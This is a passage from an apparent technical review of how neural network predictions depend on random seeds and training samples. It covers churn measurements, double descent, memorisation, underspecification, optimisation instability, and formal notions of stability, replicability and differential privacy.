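These ratios may be slightly too high. An average over a few seeds still contains some seed variation, which counts as a difference between training sets. A rough calculation that treats the entropy terms as variances suggests that this raises the ratio by at most 0.1 with ten seeds and at most 0.25 with four. The ImageNet ratio could therefore be as low as 0.25.

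Jain and Bates averaged over seeds first, as Neal did, so both studies put the interaction in the seed term. Their disagreement therefore cannot come from the order of averaging, and more likely comes from how they varied the data. Neal drew bootstrap samples, which omit about 37% of the examples. Jain and Bates gave every example a random positive weight so that the network would still see all of them. A network that can fit every example exactly can also do so under any positive weights, so reweighting probably changes its predictions less than removing examples does. If so, Jain and Bates's resampling term underestimates the effect of a fresh sample. Neither study tested this.

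The balance also depends on the width of the network relative to the amount of data. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained networks to reproduce polynomials, using 20 training sets and 20 initialisations in each setting. Most of the variance came from initialisation. At a fixed width, the share of the error that came from initialisation kept growing as they added examples.

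This is because extra data and extra width reduce different errors. For these polynomials, the error of an infinitely wide network falls in proportion to 1/P², where P is the number of examples. The variance from initialisation falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is now the width. The two are similar in size when P is proportional to √N, and the crossover point in the experiments moved in the same way. More examples therefore make the seed matter more relative to the sample, and more width does the opposite, as Neal found.

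This suggests that neither source is larger in general. But the polynomial tasks had no label noise, and noisy labels would probably make the effect of the sample fade more slowly. Jain and Bates's results fit the pattern only loosely. Their smallest data set has the highest ratio, but ImageNet has a higher ratio than CIFAR-10 even though it has about 25 times as many examples. The four tasks also use different networks and training methods, so they are not a clean test of the pattern.

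#### Test accuracy

Bouthillier and colleagues asked how much a benchmark score would change if someone repeated the whole experiment. They trained each network on a bootstrap sample and tested it on examples that the sample had left out, so every new training set came with a new test set. Varying only the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance in the score as resampling did. The order of the training examples had about as much effect as the initial weights.

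The new test sets probably account for most of the "data" share. If a network is wrong with probability e, its measured error on n independent test examples has variance e(1 − e)/n, because some test sets are easier than others. This formula was reasonably close to the variation that Bouthillier and colleagues observed in their three classification tasks, and they conclude that the limited size of the test set explains the variance from data sampling well. Their result is useful for judging benchmarks, but it is not good evidence that the training sample affects individual predictions more than the seed does.

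They also varied the *hyperparameters*, settings that the developer must choose before training, such as the size of each training step. Repeating an automatic search for good settings changed the scores about as much, on average, as new initial weights did. Repeating the whole development process therefore adds a source of variation that neither the law of total variance for D and s nor a change of seed includes.

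### Accuracy barely changes when hundreds of answers do

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated real differences between networks from chance differences on a particular test set. He kept the CIFAR-10 training data fixed, changed only the seed, and trained 60,000 networks for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best network beat the worst by 1.4 points.

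Jordan then split the test set in half to check whether the networks with higher scores were really better. The top quarter of networks on one half scored only 0.02 points above the average of all the networks on the other half, so choosing the best seed by its test score would have gained almost nothing on new images.

This happens because each network's errors on different images are almost independent. For one pair of test images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. A network that happens to get one image right is no more likely to get another right, so these chance differences between networks cancel out over a large enough test set.

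This also gives a way to estimate how much the networks' true accuracies differ. Let ε_i be the share of networks that are wrong on test image i. If errors are independent, the variance in test error is

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

For Jordan's data, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, slightly below the observed 0.149. The excess variance is an estimate of the real differences between networks, and corresponds to a standard deviation of just 0.033 points in accuracy on the whole population.

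The value of the same formula also implies that ε_i(1 − ε_i) averages about 2.1% over the test images. So on about 4.2% of images, twice that average, one of two networks trained with different seeds is right and the other is wrong. That share is over 100 times the standard deviation in their true accuracy. Churn must be at least about 4.2%, because two networks can also give different wrong answers.

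Jordan's figures also help interpret the benchmark study. For a network with 94.42% accuracy, drawing new test sets of 10,000 images would produce a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Changing the seed on a fixed test set produces 42% as much variance. Bouthillier and colleagues used other networks and data, but their "less than half" is about what one would expect here even if the choice of training sample had no effect on true accuracy.

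Jordan's result has exceptions. After only 4 passes through the data, the networks' true accuracies still had a standard deviation of 0.52 points, so some networks really were better than others. He also trained two versions of BERT, a language model already trained on general text, to recognise sentences with the same meaning, in 1,000 separate runs each. True accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 points for the larger one, whose training is known to be unstable. Differences between networks also grew when the test population changed. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

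#### A tiny change can have the full effect

Jordan describes earlier studies that tried to divide the seed's effect into the part from initial weights and the part from the order of the examples. They reached conflicting conclusions about which was larger. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit in one starting weight produced as much churn as changing the whole seed, which suggests why the earlier studies disagreed. Jordan reproduced this result, although it depended on the length of training.

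If training amplifies such small changes, replacing even a few examples should also be enough to change the course of training. A seed's effect with one sample would then be a poor predictor of its effect with another, and most of the seed variance would come from the interaction between seed and sample. Networks trained on two different samples would be hardly more alike with the same seed than with different seeds. This is an inference from experiments on fixed data, and testing it would require the sample-only and combined comparisons described above.

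### Repeated training of language models

Language models are expensive to train from scratch, so researchers have usually had only one run to study. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to 5 existing ones, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same collection of English documents, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The seed determined the initial weights and how the documents were shuffled and grouped.

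Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in their training loss. The individual answers were much less consistent. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with *Cohen's κ*, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

Here a is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement with the first seed peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there.

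On four-option questions, if the models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions and different answers to the other 37.5%. Stable average scores therefore do not show that a model's answers are stable. These models are small and may be choosing between options that they rate almost equally on difficult questions, so the figure may not apply to larger models.

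Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found a similar contrast in a model's predicted probabilities. They trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and estimated the lowest loss that ever-larger models could reach with this method. The estimate was 3.43 and varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds.

Kim and colleagues also averaged the log-probabilities of several models that differed only in their seeds, and rescaled the result so that the probabilities summed to 1. This makes the combined model's loss lower than the models' average loss only if their probabilities differ, and the more they differ, the lower it falls. Their fitted curve gives a loss of about 3.6 for one model with 300 million weights, and they estimate that averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce it to 3.34. The improvement of about 0.26 is much larger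 than the 0.02 variation between seeds in the estimated limit, so models with similar losses must often assign quite different probabilities to the next token.

Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, gave most of the benefit of changing both. This is consistent with the finding that a small change can have nearly the full effect of a new seed. Both language-model studies kept the documents fixed, so they measured seed variance and did not test how much a different collection of documents would have changed the answers.

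## Why a network's predictions depend on which examples it saw

Four mechanisms make a network's predictions depend on its training sample. Training can fit random errors in the labels. The sample may lack a rare kind of input, or it may leave part of the function undetermined. The optimisation that sets the weights can also magnify small differences between samples. These mechanisms often act together, but the evidence for each is different, and more data weakens some much faster than others.

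### Fitting noise

Least squares picks the weights that give the smallest total squared error on the sample. Suppose that each label is a weighted sum of d features plus random noise with variance s², and that the features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. For n examples, with n at least d + 2, the average variance of a prediction across samples is

s²d/(n − d − 1)

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove a formula for test error that gives this result and also covers models with more features than examples. With n = 100, the variance due to noise is as follows:

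| Number of features, d | Variance due to noise |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.11s² |
| 50 | 1.0s² |
| 90 | 10s² |
| 98 | 98s² |
| 102 | 100s² |
| 110 | 11s² |
| 200 | 1.0s² |
| 1,000 | 0.11s² |

At d = 90, the predictions of two models trained on separate samples have an expected squared difference of 20s², twice the variance, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The two predictions therefore typically differ by about 4.5s.

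The variance rises so steeply because, with almost as many features as examples, there is nearly always some combination of features that barely varies within the sample. Least squares estimates the slope along that combination by dividing by a very small spread, which magnifies the label noise. In a second sample, the noise is different and a different combination barely varies, so the fitted model makes large errors on different inputs. For d between 99 and 101, the expected error is infinite.

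When there are more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit every label exactly. The lower half of the table applies to the set with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent finds in this model if all the weights start at zero. In a very large model, the feature vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, and each has a squared length of about d. Fitting an error of size e in one label therefore changes the weights by a vector of length only e/√d. The changes for all n examples add up to a vector with a squared length of about ns²/d, which is also the variance they add to a new prediction. The model still fits the noise in its training labels, but that noise has much less effect on its predictions for new examples.

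A penalty on large weights also lowers the variance. *Ridge regression* minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Each singular value g of the table of inputs measures how much the sample varies along some combination of features. Least squares multiplies the noise along that combination by 1/g, while ridge regression multiplies it by g/(g² + λ). With λ = 1, the factor falls from 10 to 0.1 at g = 0.1 but hardly changes at g = 10. Ridge regression also adds bias, because it keeps only a share g²/(g² + λ) of the true slope, which is 99% at g = 10 and 1% at g = 0.1. Belkin and colleagues cite a proof by Hastie and others that the best choice of penalty removes the peak in test error.

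Even perfectly accurate labels can act like noisy ones when the model lacks relevant features. In Belkin and colleagues' formula, each missing feature adds its squared weight to s², since the model cannot distinguish the feature's effect from noise. They find the same peak at d = n in a second model, built from waves of different frequencies, with no label noise. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends their exact formulas for that model to noisy data.

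#### The same rise and fall in networks

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured how variance changes with width in ResNet34, a standard image network. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two random halves and trained a network on each half, repeating this for three splits at each width. The widths ranged from one eighth to four times the usual width. As the networks became wider, variance rose to a peak and then fell, while bias fell throughout. Bias was much larger than variance, so test error also fell throughout.

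Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures, data sets and loss functions. When they replaced some training labels with random classes, the variance increased, sometimes enough to produce a peak in the test error. One would expect this if the networks were fitting noise. Deeper networks also had slightly higher variance.

The two halves share no images, so this design is closer to a comparison of fresh samples than a bootstrap is. But it does not separate the effect of the sample from that of the seed, and the fall in variance may be due more to the seed. Neal separated the two and found that sampling variance levelled off in wide networks while seed variance fell. Yang and colleagues' own theory also suggests that the seed matters more. They prove that variance rises and then falls as width increases in a two-layer linear network with a random first layer, no label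 noise and unlimited data for each input dimension. With that much data, the choice of sample no longer matters, so all the variance in their theorem comes from the random first layer.

### Rare cases

If a large sample contains a rare type of example μ times on average, the probability that a given sample contains none is about e^(−μ). For two independent samples, the probability that exactly one contains the type is about 2e^(−μ)(1 − e^(−μ)), since either could be the one that lacks it.

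The probability that exactly one of two samples contains a given type depends on μ, the number of times the type is expected to appear in each sample. It is 17% at μ = 0.1, peaks at 50% at μ = 0.69, and falls to 46% at μ = 1, 9% at μ = 3 and 0.01% at μ = 10. Two samples are therefore most likely to differ on types expected to appear about once in each.

A missing type changes the predictions only if the network cannot predict correctly from other examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested how often a test prediction depends on a single training example. They defined the *influence* of a training example on a test example as the probability that a network gets the test example right when trained with the training example, minus the probability when trained without it. They defined *memorisation* as the influence of a training example on itself.

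Removing each example in turn and retraining would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data, 4,000 times for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 times for ImageNet. About 70% of the runs include any given example and the rest leave it out, so the same runs can be used to compare networks trained with and without each example.

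They then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Data set | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
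| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Feldman and Zhang tested whether these influences were real by removing all the influential training images from CIFAR-100 and retraining 100 times. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the affected images accounted for nearly all of that loss. The influential examples therefore helped almost exclusively with a small group of similar images.

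Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set, which reflect how the data sets were collected. But over 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these were similar images from different sources.

A rough calculation suggests that such pairs explain only a small part of churn. If exactly one of two samples contains the influential example 46% of the time, an influence of δ adds about 0.46δ² to the probability that one network is right and the other wrong. In the removal experiment, δ averaged about 0.27 for the affected images, which adds 3.3 percentage points of disagreement on those images and 0.3 points over the whole test set. In Jordan's experiments, changing only the seed produced at least 4.2% churn on CIFAR-10, an easier task. The calculation leaves out influences below 0.15, and many weak influences could together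 have a large effect. Feldman and Zhang also used subsets of one data set, so they did not observe what happens when a fresh sample contains a different example of the same rare type.

### Directions the data do not settle

Many different functions can fit a sample equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many predictors with similar error on the training population. Those predictors can still behave very differently on other inputs.

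D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 per day, but at the peak 30% of the population is infected in the first case and only 4.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early infections, they got widely varying forecasts by changing only the starting value of D in the fitting procedure.

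Their simulated data had no noise, so the starting point alone determined the solution. With noisy data, the solution also depends on the sample. Suppose a label depends on two features, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.99. A large sample gives a good estimate of their combined effect but a poor estimate of each feature's separate effect. This hardly matters on the training population, where the features nearly always move together and the variance of a least-squares prediction is about 2s²/n, where s² is the noise variance and n is the sample size. On a population where the features vary independently, the variance of the same model's predictions is about 50 times as large.

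Neighbouring genetic variants are often highly correlated, so a genetic risk score can often use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores for predicting eye pressure, each using a randomly chosen variant from every cluster of correlated ones. The scores performed about equally well on British test participants but varied much more on participants classed as "non-British". Scores' ranks in the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135). In ordinary training, the choice among correlated variants would depend on chance correlations in the sample.

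When a model has more weights than examples, the examples leave some directions in its weights undetermined, and this affects its predictions even on the training population. In Belkin and colleagues' noiseless model with d weights and n examples, where d > n, the solution with the smallest weights recovers only the part of the true function that lies in the n directions the examples span. Those directions differ between samples, so the predictions do too. The paper's formulas imply that the variance of a prediction is (n/d)(1 − n/d) times the variance of the true labels. At d = 2n this is a quarter, so the expected squared disagreement between two models trained on independent samples is half the variance of the labels, even though every label is correct. As d grows further, the variance shrinks, but only because the predictions shrink towards zero.

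D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of those photographs. The copies were also tested on ObjectNet, whose photographs show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Pairs of networks disagreed on 50.9% of these photographs, compared with 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same classes.

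The networks disagreed on ObjectNet partly because the task is hard. They were right on only 26% of the photographs, and two wrong networks can easily give different wrong answers. The pixelated images are better evidence because the networks' accuracies also varied on them. The training data stayed the same in both tests, so the results show that the networks could reach many solutions, but not how strongly a new sample would favour one over another.

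### Optimisation that magnifies small differences

Training can turn a tiny initial difference into a large final one. For example, the made-up loss (w² − 1)², with a single weight w, has minima at w = −1 and w = 1 and a local maximum at w = 0. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 multiplies a small w by about 1.2 at each step. Two runs that start at w = −10⁻¹⁰ and w = 10⁻¹⁰ take about 114 steps to reach −0.1 and 0.1, and then settle in different minima.

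Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, ran the one-bit experiment that Jordan later reproduced. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, 100 times for each source of randomness. When all the sources of randomness varied, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images. They then held all the sources constant and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, in one case about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Pairs still disagreed on 10.6% of images.

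In one comparison, the accuracies of the altered and original networks differed by 0.2 percentage points after the first pass through the data and by 10.4 points after the third, but both networks were about 90% accurate by the end of training. Results were similar for a small language model, with 17.7% disagreement after one-bit changes and 17.4% when everything varied.

In linear models, the same one-bit change altered no test predictions. Their loss is convex, so two runs can't end up in separate minima. The instability appeared when Summers and Dinneen added a single hidden layer.

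Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested when during training this sensitivity occurs. They copied a partly trained network, altered one copy slightly, and then trained both with the same batches and other random choices. They then measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, relative to its values at the ends. A large rise, or *barrier*, means that the networks have settled in different valleys of the loss landscape.

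At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. After only 0.5% of training, the same small changes had much less effect, and after half of training only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, had any. Kwok and colleagues also reordered the networks' hidden units to match as closely as possible, which does not affect predictions. The barriers did not shrink, so the networks had probably learned different functions.

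Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between two networks did not grow exponentially over training, as it would if every step magnified a small initial difference by the same factor. They say the actual pattern of growth still needs an explanation.

Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of its 500 passes through the data, then let the random choices vary until the end. Accuracy varied nearly as much as when the choices varied from the start. Kwok and colleagues, whose timing results seem to differ, made only a single change. A new sample is more like the continuing change, because it alters the batches throughout training. Stability against one small late change therefore doesn't guarantee that later examples have little effect.

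Both experiments kept the training data fixed, so neither measures how much churn a new sample would add to the churn from a new seed.

### What more data removes

In a model of fixed size, adding examples eventually removes the effect of noise. With 90 features, going from 100 examples to 1,000 cuts the noise variance from 10s² to 0.1s². But if the model grows with the data, to 900 features for 1,000 examples, the variance is still 9.1s². Without a penalty, adding examples can even increase the variance for a while. With 110 features, going from 50 examples to 100 raises it from 0.85s² to 11s², because the number of examples is approaching the number of features.

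Rare cases are harder to remove, because a larger sample makes some types common but brings others, previously almost always absent, into the range where one sample has them and another does not. Feldman and Zhang give the Zipf distribution as a typical example of a population with many rare types. In it, the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. For a population with a million types, one can calculate the share of future inputs whose type appears in exactly one of two samples:

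| Examples in each sample | Share of inputs whose type is in only one sample |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 8.7% |
| 10 million | 3.6% |
| 100 million | almost 0 |

Increasing the sample size from 10,000 to 1 million examples hardly reduces the share, which falls quickly only once the samples are large enough to contain most of the types. This calculation treats the types as unrelated, so a network that can generalise from common types to rare ones would do better.

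More data can determine the directions that a sample leaves undetermined only if the population contains the necessary information. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, enough data will separate their effects, but this takes about 50 times as many examples as for independent features. If the features always move together in the training population, no number of examples will separate their effects, and models trained on different samples can still disagree on inputs where the features do not move together.

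D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a network that its developers first trained on a much bigger collection of images. Pairs of BiT networks disagreed on 25.3% of the ObjectNet photographs, half as many as for ResNet-50. The lower disagreement cannot be attributed to the extra data alone, because BiT is also larger and more accurate than ResNet-50, and all 30 copies started from the same pre-trained weights.

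Instability in optimisation does not depend directly on the number of examples, because more data does not make a network's loss convex. Summers and Dinneen found 20.7% disagreement between 18-layer networks trained on ImageNet, compared with 4.8% between 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images. This does not mean that more data increases instability, since ImageNet is a harder task with 1,000 classes, but a large data set clearly does not prevent it. More data can still help indirectly by improving accuracy, which limits how much networks can disagree. On MNIST, where accuracy was 99.1%, disagreement was only 0.56%.

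Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were generally far more stable than randomly initialised ones. Image networks became more stable with longer pre-training, but language models did not always do so. On two of the language tasks, the versions of BERT with the most pre-training had the largest barriers after further training.

The disagreement that Prastalo and Jablonka measured on BACE declines much more slowly than the 1/n rate for fitting noise in a fixed least-squares model. Rare types of molecule, undetermined directions and unstable optimisation could each slow the decline, but the measurement does not show which of them do.

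## Stability and replicability: formal guarantees against a changed sample

Learning theory defines a learner's weak dependence on its sample in several ways. Some definitions compare training sets that differ in one example, and others compare two independent samples. They also differ in whether the loss, a prediction or the whole model has to stay the same.

### The definitions

Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced *uniform stability* in *Stability and Generalization* (2002). A learner is uniformly stable with bound β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any input-label pair by at most β. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, use a weaker version, *leave-one-out stability*, which limits only the average change in the loss on the removed example. They construct a learner that is perfectly leave-one-out stable, although the label it gives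 each input depends on whether some other example is in the training set.

*Stability of individual predictions* means that replacing any one example changes the prediction for any input by at most b. Uniform stability implies this for some losses. If predictions lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is the absolute error, the loss on an input labelled 0 is the prediction itself, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. (Replacing an example is a removal plus an addition, which doubles the bound.)

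*Differential privacy* applies to the whole model. Its purpose is to stop anyone from inferring from the model whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A randomised learner A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set Y of possible models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y] + δ

Black and Fredrikson prove that if training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, removing one training record changes the probability of any label by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. When δ is negligible, this bound is about 0.01 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 1 it is about 1.72, which provides no guarantee because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

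However, privacy doesn't guarantee that two runs agree. A learner that ignores its data and tosses a coin to choose between "always yes" and "always no" is perfectly private, but two runs with independent tosses give opposite answers half the time.

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, compare two independent samples S and S′ and require the same model from both. A learner is *ρ-replicable* if, for every population,

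Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

where r is a seed that both runs share. (They called this reproducibility and said that they would use "replicability" in later work.) *Global stability* requires the same model with some minimum probability even when each run has its own seed. At any given level of agreement this is harder to achieve, because sharing the seed can only raise the probability that the two models match.

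Requiring the two models to be identical is very strict, so *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) relaxes the requirement in two ways. *Pointwise replicability* requires that, for any given input, the two models give different labels with probability below ρ. This probability is the cross-sample churn at that input, except that the two runs share a seed. *Approximate replicability* requires that, with probability above 1 − ρ, the two models disagree on at most a fraction γ of the population.

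Within each half of this table, the requirements become roughly stricter from top to bottom:

| Property | What changes | What must stay the same, or nearly so | Do the runs share a seed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out stability | One example | Loss on that example, on average | Not specified |
| Uniform stability | One example | Loss on any example | Not specified |
| Stability of individual predictions | One example | Prediction for any input | Not specified |
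| Differential privacy | One example | Probability of every set of models | No |
| Pointwise replicability | Whole sample | Label of any one input | Yes |
| Approximate replicability | Whole sample | Labels of most inputs | Yes |
| Replicability | Whole sample | The model | Yes |
| Global stability | Whole sample | The model | No |

Stability and replicability can't be ranked on a single scale. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that differential privacy, a form of stability, must hold for every possible data set, including very unusual ones, whereas replicability only has to hold for samples drawn from the same population.

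Replicability and privacy are nevertheless closely connected. A replicable learner can be converted into a private one, and *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes this conversion as efficient. The reverse conversion starts from a private learner that outputs each model with similar probability on two fresh samples. Both runs use the shared seed to go through the same random list of candidate models, and each accepts a candidate with a probability that depends on its own data. They usually accept the same one. But if there are 2^d possible models, the search can take time exponential in d, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient conversion works for every task.

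### From one replaced example to a fresh sample

Even if no single training example matters much, a fresh sample is guaranteed to give similar predictions only if b is small enough.

For a fixed input and seed, let f(S) be the prediction after training on S. As with the threshold learner, we can turn S into an independent sample S′ by replacing its n examples one at a time. Each replacement changes the prediction by at most b, so f(S) and f(S′) differ by at most nb. With n = 10,000 and b = 0.001, the bound is 10, which is useless if the prediction is a probability, because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

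Adding up the steps ignores the fact that many of the moves cancel, which the *Efron–Stein inequality* takes into account. If S⁽ⁱ⁾ is S with its i-th example replaced by a fresh draw, then

Var(f(S)) ≤ ½ Σ E[(f(S) − f(S⁽ⁱ⁾))²]

Each of the n terms is at most b², so the variance is at most nb²/2. The expected squared disagreement is twice the variance, so it is at most nb². In the example this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.1.

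b is squared because the bound comes from adding variances. If the examples are revealed one by one, each changes the expected final prediction by an amount that averages zero, whatever came before. The changes are therefore uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The bound is close to the best possible. For the share of heads in n fair coin flips, b = 1/n, and the expected squared disagreement across two sets of flips is 1/(2n), half of nb².

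If b = c/√n, the bound is c² however large the sample is. Two probabilities from independent samples can't have an expected squared disagreement above 0.5 anyway, so the bound says nothing once c exceeds about 0.71. This is a real limit and not just a weakness of the proof. Consider a made-up learner that ignores the input, counts the positive labels H in its sample, and predicts

½ + (H − n/2)/√n

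cut off at 0 and 1. With 10,000 examples, replacing one label moves the prediction by at most 0.01. But if the labels are fair coin flips, H has a standard deviation of √n/2, and the predictions from two fresh samples typically differ by about 0.5. More data do not reduce this gap.

Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia (2026) needed this kind of argument in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* for a learner that relies on many counts. Replacing one example changes each count by at most 1, so m replacements could change it by as much as m. They prove that, except with probability δ, every count differs by less than 3√(m ln(1/δ)) between two fresh samples. For m = 10,000 and δ = 1%, this bound is about 644, compared with 10,000 from adding up the replacements.

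#### Labels are harder than probabilities

The Efron–Stein inequality uses squared changes, and squaring reduces a change of 0.001 to 0.000001 but leaves a change of 0 or 1 the same. For predicted labels, the inequality therefore gives no better bound than replacing the examples one at a time and adding up the probabilities that each replacement changes the label. Either way, churn between fresh samples is at most n times the probability that one replacement changes the label.

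Noivirt and colleagues give an example of how large the difference can be. The learner returns the smallest linear subspace that contains all m vectors in its sample. Each draw is a particular vector outside a subspace V with probability 1/m, and otherwise comes from V. The learner returns V if its sample lacks the outside vector, and a larger subspace otherwise. With m = 10,000, replacing one example changes the answer about once in 13,600 trials, but two fresh samples give different answers 46.5% of the time. Any rare input expected once per sample appears in exactly one of two fresh samples at about that rate.

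A small b makes a label change unlikely if the average prediction is far enough from the boundary. McDiarmid's inequality, which Noivirt and colleagues also use, bounds the probability that f(S) falls at least t below its average by exp(−2t²/(nb²)). With nb² = 0.01, an input whose average predicted probability is 0.8 has at most about a 1.5 in 100 million chance of a prediction below 0.5. For an average of 0.55, the bound is 61%, which is almost useless.

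If b limits only the change in the prediction averaged over random seeds, nb² bounds twice the sampling variance, and the variance from the seeds must be added separately. Differential privacy limits the change in this seed-averaged prediction. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the resulting bound on squared disagreement is about 1, so ε must be well below 1/√n for privacy to guarantee any agreement between networks trained on fresh samples.

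### Deep networks when one person is left out

Black and Fredrikson tested how much ordinary networks react to the loss of a single example. They define *leave-one-out unfairness* for a person x as

max |Pr[h_S(x) = k] − Pr[h_{S∖i}(x) = k]|

where h_S is the model trained on S, S∖i is S without example i, and the maximum is over all examples i and labels k. The name comes from the idea that a loan decision is arbitrary if it depends on whether some unrelated person happened to be in the training data.

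Black and Fredrikson used five data sets, on credit, income, brain recordings, clothing images and faces. For each one they trained a baseline network and 100 more (50 for the faces), each with a different example left out of the training data. They gave all the networks for a data set the same seed and turned off the sources of randomness in the hardware. They then counted the inputs whose predicted label changed in at least one retraining.

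The share ranged from about 4% to about 77%, with 7% for credit, 10% for income and 77% for faces. These are totals over 50 or 100 removals, so a single removal has a smaller but not negligible effect. Every removal tested changed at least one other prediction. In one case, leaving out a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry changed 603 income predictions, about 2% of the data set. One was for a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a degree, whom the original network had classed as a high earner with 87% confidence.

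The figure for faces is less reliable than the others because the program generated new pairs of faces throughout training, which left some randomness uncontrolled. Black and Fredrikson report similar instability on a smaller, fixed set of pairs, where the network was less accurate.

A larger training set did not clearly help. The network for clothing images was trained on 60,000 examples and the one for credit on 800, but their results were within one percentage point of each other. Linear models were much more stable on every data set except the faces, and most of the labels that changed were ones the model had predicted with low confidence. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, roughly doubled the number of affected inputs on most data sets. Averaging a network's outputs over random noise in the input made little difference.

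Black and Fredrikson also retrained the networks with 100 different seeds, and about as many predictions changed as when they left out one person's data. The changes after leaving that person out therefore don't show that the data contained something important. We would expect this similarity if training magnifies any small difference, as Summers and Dinneen found when they altered one bit of one weight. Leaving out an example also changes which examples share a batch, so it disturbs training from the first pass.

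Fixing the seed also changes what the experiment measures. The definition of leave-one-out unfairness averages over the learner's random choices, but with one seed each probability is either 0 or 1. An input whose label flips in this experiment might have a 60% chance of a "yes" over all seeds, whether or not the person is in the training set. Feldman and Zhang, who averaged over thousands of runs, found that only a small share of test images depended strongly on a single memorised training image. With a fixed seed, a network's b can be close to 1, which makes the bound nb² useless. The seed-averaged network may be far more stable, but nobody has shown that its b is small enough for a worst-case guarantee.

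### Neighbouring data sets

Some changes to a training set are deliberate. For instance, a developer must choose how to fill gaps in a table of incomes. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) treat this as a choice between *k-neighbouring* data sets, which have the same size and differ in exactly k examples, where k is much smaller than the size of either set.

*Predictive multiplicity* is the existence of several models that are about equally good but give conflicting predictions for the same individual. One measure of it is the share of test inputs on which at least two models with training loss below a fixed cut-off conflict. This measure takes into account all the models below the cut-off, rather than comparing one trained model with another.

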